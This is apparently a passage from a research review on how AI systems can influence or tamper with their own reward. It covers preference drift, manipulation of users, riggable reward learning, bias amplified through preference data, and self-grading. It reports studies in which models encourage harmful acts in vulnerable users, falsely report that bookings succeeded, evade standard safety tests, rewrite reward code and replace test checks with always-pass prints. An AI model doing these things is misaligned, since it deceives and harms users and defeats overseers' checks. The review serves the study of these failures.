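| Survey questions on global issues | US respondents | Respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradual |
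| UltraFeedback | One reward model (PairRM) | Another (ArmoRM) | Sudden |
| Helpful-Harmless | A score for helpfulness | A score for safety | Sudden or gradual |

Son and colleagues measured how often the policy's implicit reward was higher for the response that the new preferences favoured. On the survey questions, this accuracy was more than 60% for NS-DPO and about 55% for ordinary DPO. Writing the time step into the prompt hardly helped ordinary DPO. The advantage of NS-DPO reached about 20 points when the change was sudden, recent and reversed most of the labels, and was more than 10 points when preferences moved gradually from helpfulness to safety. On UltraFeedback, the two methods did about equally well when no more than 70% of the labels differed or when there was no drift.

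For the helpfulness and safety tests, the researchers calculated γ from the time of the change, which a developer would not know. The accuracy figures also measure only how well the policy ranks existing responses, and a policy that ranks well can still write poor responses. The method also assumes that a model should follow the newest preferences. In the survey experiment, preferences shifted because the respondents were different people, not because anyone changed their mind, and the loss function provides no way to decide whether a model should then abandon the earlier group's opinions.

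### Inferring current preferences from an unreliable signal

NS-DPO produces a fixed policy, but an agent that keeps working while preferences change has to estimate the current ones as it goes. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) studies an agent with several objectives, such as speed and energy efficiency. Hidden weights ω set how much each objective currently matters, and a hidden budget limits the cost the agent may incur at each step. The agent receives an announced version of both. In the drift tests, the hidden values change every 50 steps, the announced weights are noisy, and the announced budget arrives 20 steps late.

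BECON's history encoder, a recurrent neural network, reads the last L steps and produces its own estimates of the weights and the budget, with a measure of uncertainty uᵢ for each objective. The agent then combines the announced weight ω̂ᵢ with the inferred one:

(1 − αᵢ) ω̂ᵢ + αᵢ ωᵢ(inferred), with αᵢ = α_max exp(−uᵢ).

A small correction then makes the weights add up to one. If the announced weight is 0.8, the inferred weight is 0.4 and α_max is 0.5, the combined weight is 0.6 when u is 0 and about 0.77 when u is 2. The agent follows the announcement more closely when the inference is more uncertain. BECON combines the budgets in the same way, using the average of the αᵢ.

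Bui and Huynh prove that the error of the inferred weights is at most

A L^−½ + √2 ρ(L + 1)/2,

where ρ is the speed of the drift and A describes how noisy the evidence is. The first term is noise and the second is lag, and the best history length again grows as (A/ρ)^⅔. The proof assumes that the history contains enough information to identify the preferences. In the paper's model, however, hidden preferences don't affect the environment or the rewards for each objective. The only evidence about them is the series of past announcements, so the network can do little more than smooth out their noise. In an assistance game, by contrast, the person's own behaviour also provides evidence of what she wants.

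The researchers compared BECON with three earlier methods on simulated robots and on heating and cooling a building. BECON had the highest average reward under the current hidden weights in all eight drift tests, though the margin varied widely.

| Task (number of objectives) | BECON | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (2) | 4.68 | 4.32 |
| Ant (4) | 9.33 | 8.57 |
| HalfCheetah (5) | 5.63 | 5.03 |
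| Humanoid (2) | 4.45 | 3.37 |
| Building (9) | 7.08 | 7.03 |

BECON also never exceeded its budget, but this is weak evidence that it tracked the budget. The other methods also had no violations in 21 of their 24 results. BECON's average cost was at most 0.002, while the hidden budget was always at least 0.005, so the agent could comply without knowing the current budget.

Tests of different history lengths are consistent with the theory that a short history is better than none but a longer one may be worse. The table shows the average reward.

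| History length L | HalfCheetah (2) | Ant (4) | HalfCheetah (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.40 | 7.33 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 4.40 | 8.34 | 6.50 |
| 4 | **4.54** | **8.60** | **6.98** |
| 8 | 4.41 | 7.98 | 4.16 |
| 16 | 4.40 | 7.94 | 5.92 |

The low value at L = 8 in the last column doesn't fit a smooth trade-off, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

The result most relevant to oversight comes from varying α_max, the greatest weight the agent can give to its own inference. On the five-objective task, the average reward was 5.31 when α_max was 0 and 6.94 when it was 0.25, but only 1.66 when it was 1. An agent that could override the announced preferences when its confidence was high did much worse than one that always accepted them. On the four-objective Ant task, changing α_max made almost no difference.

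### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Developers can also change the reward themselves. In iterated RLHF, they train a policy, collect new preferences between its responses, retrain the reward model on those preferences and train the policy again. The new preferences cover the kinds of response the policy has learned to produce, which the original data may have lacked.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. This model stayed the same throughout, so the simulated preferences never drifted. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters and the policy had 410 million. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, a hundredth of what Coste and colleagues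 used in many of their runs, so it did little to stop the policies from overoptimising.

The researchers compared three options for each of three choices:

- **Data:** train the reward model on the latest round's comparisons, on those of all rounds, or on a mixed sample no larger than one round.
- **Reward model:** use the latest one, an ensemble of the models from all rounds, or a single model with their average weights.
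- **Starting policy:** begin each round from the base policy, from the previous round's policy, or from a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights.

Overoptimisation decreased from round to round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the base policy. When each round began from the base policy, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every option.

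Keeping all the data worked best, partly because it gave the reward model 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so the first round here may also have had too little data. The amount of data doesn't explain the whole improvement, though, because training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also gave a much better result than the first round, which used the same number.

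With the smaller reward models, neither ensembling nor averaging weights clearly improved on using the latest model alone. By the fourth round with the larger models, ensembles that used the mean or minimum score nearly matched the results of keeping all the data.

The choice of starting policy mattered most after a policy had overoptimised. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that sampled data in the same way but returned to the base policy improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become less varied. A policy that nearly always uses the same trick rarely produces an alternative for training to reinforce. Its preference data may also become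 less useful, because comparing two responses with the same fault provides little evidence against that fault. Blending the weights helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

Correcting the reward model doesn't necessarily correct a policy that has already exploited it. Developers need to keep an earlier policy to return to, although if they return to it, they lose whatever useful behaviour the later policy had learned.

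The researchers also looked for mismatches that average scores can hide. They rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and spread, then compared the two distributions. In every round, the difference eventually grew again as the policy moved further from the base policy. This measure can reveal a mismatch among very high scores, but it can't confirm that the two models agree. If the gold model scored three responses 1, 2 and 3 and the proxy scored them 3, 2 and 1, the distributions would be identical.

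Repeated rounds of retraining would ideally end at a stable reward model. If developers trained a policy on that reward model and then retrained it on the policy's responses, they would get the same reward model again. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady convergence to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. They note that training with PPO generally violates this condition. Even a stable reward model would keep any error that its raters consistently make.

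### Why a falling score is ambiguous

These results lead to conflicting advice because they come from different settings. Son and colleagues are right to reduce the weight of old comparisons, since preferences changed in their setting. Wolf and colleagues get the best results by keeping all the comparisons, but they studied preferences that stayed fixed. A developer who sees satisfaction fall has to work out whether preferences have changed.

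The reward model's own score is a poor guide. Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, and in Wolf and colleagues' experiments each new reward model started with a new random output layer, so a drop between rounds may be only a change of scale. Human approval is easier to interpret, but a fall from 70% to 60% could still have at least three causes:

- **Changed preferences.** The same people now approve of 60% of the same kinds of response.
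- **Changed raters.** One group approves of 80% of responses and another of 40%. Their shares of the rating pool went from 75% and 25% to half each, and nobody's opinion changed.
- **A hacked reward model.** People still approve of 70% of ordinary responses, but a quarter of the policy's responses now contain padding that the reward model likes, and people approve of only 30% of those.

Each of these three causes produces exactly 60%, so collecting more of the same ratings would not distinguish them. The developer needs stored responses from before the fall and a panel of earlier raters willing to return. If the developer uses the same prompts throughout, the three causes would produce different results.

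| Cause | Old responses, current raters | Old responses, returning panel | New responses, returning panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed preferences | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Changed raters | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Hacked reward model | 70% | 70% | 60% |

The last pattern shows that the policy's responses got worse by an unchanged standard, but doesn't show why. If the reward model scores the new responses above the old ones, it is rewarding the decline. If it also scores them lower, the problem is probably elsewhere in training. The same reward model has to score both sets, because scores from different rounds' reward models aren't comparable.

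The right response depends on the cause. If preferences have changed, the developer has reason to discount old data. If the raters have changed, the developer can keep the old data and reweight the rater groups to match the people the system is meant to serve. If the policy has hacked the reward model, the old comparisons are still valid, and the developer should add labels for the new responses and restart training from an earlier policy. Treating a hack as drift would discard good evidence and might leave the damaged policy in place.

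Reliably distinguishing 60% approval from 70% takes about 350 independent ratings for each set of responses, or fewer if the same people rate the same responses both times. A real drop in approval may also have several causes at once, and the returning panel may not be typical of everyone who rated before. Because the test starts only when approval falls, it can miss a hack that consists of errors raters don't notice, since approval may then stay at 70% or even rise.

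## Rewards that the agent itself can change

When people's tastes drift for reasons unrelated to the agent, the agent should usually follow their latest feedback. This is unsafe if the agent can cause the drift, because changing what people want may earn more reward than giving them what they want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health. She would then be truly satisfied, so her ratings would not reveal a problem, even though the Alice who made the first request would be horrified.

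### A reward that depends on a state of mind

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process by adding a person's cognitive state, θ, to the state of the world, s. The cognitive state covers anything that affects how she judges the agent's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's action a affects both parts of the next state:

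T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

The same action can now have a different reward under each θ. Unless one policy is best under every θ, "the best policy" is undefined until someone decides which θ's rewards count.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His rewards are as follows.

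| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state, and his cognitive state at each step determines the reward for that step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Always showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. If H is at least 3, the policy that maximizes total reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

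Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and cannot change back after switching from one to the other. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the best average without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy causes the change, because the gain keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds the fixed initial loss.

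### Whose preferences should count

The paper compares eight objectives. Five of them give these totals for Bob over three steps.

| Preferences that judge each step | Never influence | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | **30** | −300 |
| Final | 30 | **300** |
| Current | 30 | **100** |
| Those he would have had without the system | **30** | −300 |
| Current, but the system may not alter how they develop | **30** | Not allowed |

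Judging by final preferences is the most dangerous option here. Once influenced, Bob approves of every step that changed him, including the first, so the agent is rewarded for influencing him even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to ordinary RLHF, in which people rate a response after reading it and the response can affect how they rate it. They compare judging by current preferences to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time.

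The other three objectives protect Bob, but a second example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired she dislikes nudges (−100), but once energised she wants them (100), even for times when she is tired. Under all three objectives, the trainer should not nudge her. A person may well think that the preferences Bob has in his natural state and Diana has when energised should decide what the agent does, but a formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases the same way.

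Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can also entrench a bad state. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward, the best policy under that reward keeps him one, and pulls him back if he recovers. Retraining the reward model may not help, because the influenced Bob will ask for more of the same.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead an assistant to influence that person. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he later rates each step at −10. An assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without it does the same, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone.

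Forbidding any change in how preferences develop protects Derek, but it also rules out much of what people want from a therapist or a teacher. Another option is to make the agent consider only the next step, which removes some incentives to influence people but creates others. It protects Bob in his natural state, but it rewards clickbait, which raises engagement now and makes readers lose trust later. A longer horizon would account for that loss of trust, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

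### Whether any objective avoids both faults

Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious objective, ParetoUD. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these, the objective selects a policy that no other can beat under one reward function without doing worse under another. This allows influence that all of the person's possible selves would accept. For Bob and Diana, however, each intervention loses 110 points under the reward function that penalizes it, so only doing nothing qualifies.

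The paper concludes that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful, and that there may be no straightforward solution. This conclusion rests on a list of objectives and a few small examples, so it is not an impossibility theorem. The comparison between Bob and Diana is more general, because it applies to any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure. But the authors acknowledge that the comparison works partly because the model leaves out information that would distinguish the two cases. They also note that their reward functions can't directly express a preference about being influenced, such as Diana's consent to nudges. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

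One defense of current preferences is that, if the numbers are right, the influenced Bob gains more than the natural Bob loses, so the system should influence him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires adding up rewards over time and comparing them between different selves, and philosophers dispute both. The numbers might also depend on how Bob expects the system to use them. If the natural Bob knew that the gains from influence would outweigh his loss over a long period, he could report a larger loss to prevent it. The influenced Bob could then report a larger gain, and the two could keep raising their numbers indefinitely.

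Another reply is that a person has one true reward function behind these changing judgements, and the agent should learn it. But learning it would require a correct model of how people err, and the authors doubt that anyone will have one.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts the formal model but argues that ParetoUD shows why robustness isn't enough, because requiring agreement among all possible selves makes alignment trivial unless there is also a standard for judging changes in preference. That seems right, but supplying the standard is the hard part, and it remains to be done. Some influence on feedback is deliberate and may be useful. For example, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to influence the preferences people express so that those preferences fit the model of human choice a learning algorithm assumes.

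### When the posterior becomes sure of the wrong reward

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows what can go wrong when an agent learns its reward and pursues it at the same time. These problems can arise even for an agent with a reward posterior, which may seem safer because it tries to discover the reward instead of taking one as given.

In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child decides on a career by asking one parent. The answer determines which career is right, and the reward is 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact about the world. But suppose the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. The child then asks the mother, becomes certain that banking is right, and collects 10 without learning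 anything. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

A riggable process can even make an agent act against every reward it is considering. Suppose visiting the mother subtracts one point whichever career is right. Asking her is then worse than asking the father under both the banker's reward (9 instead of 10) and the doctor's (0 instead of 1). The child still asks her, because that leads to 9 points as a banker, while asking the father leads to 1 point as a doctor.

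A learning process is unriggable if the reward function it leads to, averaged over what might happen, is the same for every policy. Designers could check this in a simulation without knowing the true reward, but an agent may still gain by manipulating a process that passes. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to win. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards for a white win and a black win, so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent prefers to swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

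The paper's stronger condition is that the learning process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't alter. Any learning process can meet this condition if the agent uses the reward it would have learned under some fixed default policy. But this is the same kind of baseline as the preferences people would have had anyway, so it could also leave Diana on the couch.

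The same problem arises with ratings. Suppose an agent starts with even odds on whether Bob likes conspiracy theories, and expects 80% approval if he does and 20% if he doesn't. The agent turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then approves of 16 out of 20 items. Its odds that he likes them rise to 4¹², or about 17 million to one. Comparing predictions with observations can expose a posterior whose hypotheses are all wrong, but it doesn't detect the error here because the agent predicted 80% approval and observed 80%. An agent that allowed for its own influence would expect 80% approval from the influenced Bob under either hypothesis, so its odds would stay even. To do that, it needs a correct model of how it affects him.

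Other safeguards fail for related reasons. Five reward models trained on Bob's new ratings would probably all learn that he likes conspiracy theories, so they would rarely disagree. A method that discounts old feedback would give less weight to the ratings he gave before the agent influenced him, which are the best evidence of that influence. Even an agent that waits for his permission would get it. Developers could compare users with a similar group who never used the system to see whether it had changed people's preferences, but the comparison would not show whether they should welcome the change.

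### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to exploit the people who rate it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, and used other language models to simulate its users. They repeatedly collected conversations, had the simulated users mark them with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and retrained the model on the results. The experiment used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions.

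Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy-like chats, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When the booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of a harmful action because users who took it gave better ratings later in the conversation. This setting is closest to Bob's case, since the model gained by changing what users did and experienced. In the other settings, it mostly learned which responses users would reward.

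The researchers then made only some therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everybody else appropriate advice. Average ratings would hardly reveal this, because even if approval among the gameable users rose from 0 to 100%, the overall average would rise by only two percentage points.

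Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores were the same as the original model's. Adding safety data, even up to 75% of the training mix, improved the scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

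The main weakness of the experiment is that it used only simulated users, which Williams and colleagues prompted to reward harmful responses in certain situations. They also describe the advice setting as unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does with such feedback but doesn't measure how common it is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real use. It examined conversations with the potential to disempower users, for instance by distorting their beliefs or choices. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better response.

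Reading conversations from the training distribution is a more promising form of oversight than testing the finished model on general benchmarks. If 2% of conversations involve gameable users, a random sample of 150 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The reader must still recognise the harm, and in the booking and advice settings the judge model often failed to detect it.

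### Policies that shape their own preference data

An agent can also influence its reward without influencing anyone's preferences. In RLHF, the policy usually writes the responses that people compare, so patterns in those responses affect what the reward model learns. *Alignment Tampering* demonstrates this with a model trained so that, when a prompt contained "can you", its good answers mentioned "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

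In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the keyword, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human raters showed a similar pattern. On pairs with otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without the keyword 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the answer with the keyword 76.9% of the time. Training against this reward model raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%. Under best-of-n sampling, the same method also amplified sexist claims, brand promotion and statements favouring the model's own survival.

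Each safeguard that *Alignment Tampering* tested had a cost or failed:

| Reward model | Highest share of answers with the keyword | Highest win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight average of several models (WARM) | 100% | Above 90% |
| InfoRM, which filters out irrelevant features | 59% | 64% |
| RRM, which adds data to separate quality from artefacts | 67% | 70% |

Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model suppressed the keyword by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly. Four outside reward models that penalized the keyword still selected more answers containing it as n grew, because those answers were better. Unlike an ordinary shared error, this problem can occur even when the evaluators judge every answer correctly, because the policy produces quality and bias only together.

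The researchers deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the policy, and they say it is an open question whether such a link arises in normal training. Even an uncommon link might matter, because in a test that mixed skewed pairs into ordinary preference data, 5% skewed pairs were enough to amplify the bias about as much as the original dataset did.

### Tampering with the score

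An agent can change its reward most directly by altering the program or record that produces it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that tampering yields more reward than honest work if the agent can always tamper and honest work never earns the maximum reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, tampering always gives 1, and honest work gives at most r < 1 per step. With discount factor γ, tampering forever earns 1/(1 − γ). One honest step followed by the best possible future earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r however much the agent values future rewards.

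They tested the idea by having two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions and grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95, while its actual score, based on overlap with reference summaries, was about 0.05. With an external reward, the actual score was about 0.20. When the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect the reward, it still overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

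The self-graded reward contained no information about the summary's quality, so the drop in quality is unsurprising. The result shows that training can lead models to tamper with their reward when tampering is easy, but it doesn't show that they will search for harder ways to do it. Mistral-7B inflated its grades in arithmetic while still getting 75% of the answers right, so good performance on a task doesn't prove that a model's self-assigned grades are accurate.

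Evidence on more deliberate tampering is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models in a series of increasingly exploitable environments. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. This happened in less than 1% of trials, but neither retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated it. The review describes the finding as concerning but the curriculum as artificial, and *Alignment Tampering* adds that the files the models edited did not affect their actual training. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models with write access to the tests that grade their code replace the checks with print statements that always pass.

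Uncertainty about the reward would help here only if the agent treated the score as evidence about its goal. An agent that wanted working code, and knew it had rewritten a test, would not take passing that test as evidence that the code works. Standard reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior produced the score. An ensemble of reward models or a penalty for unfamiliar outputs can't correct this if the agent can overwrite the final score, so developers need to keep the scoring program and its records where the agent can't change them. They have no equivalent way to protect a person's opinion when the reward depends on it.
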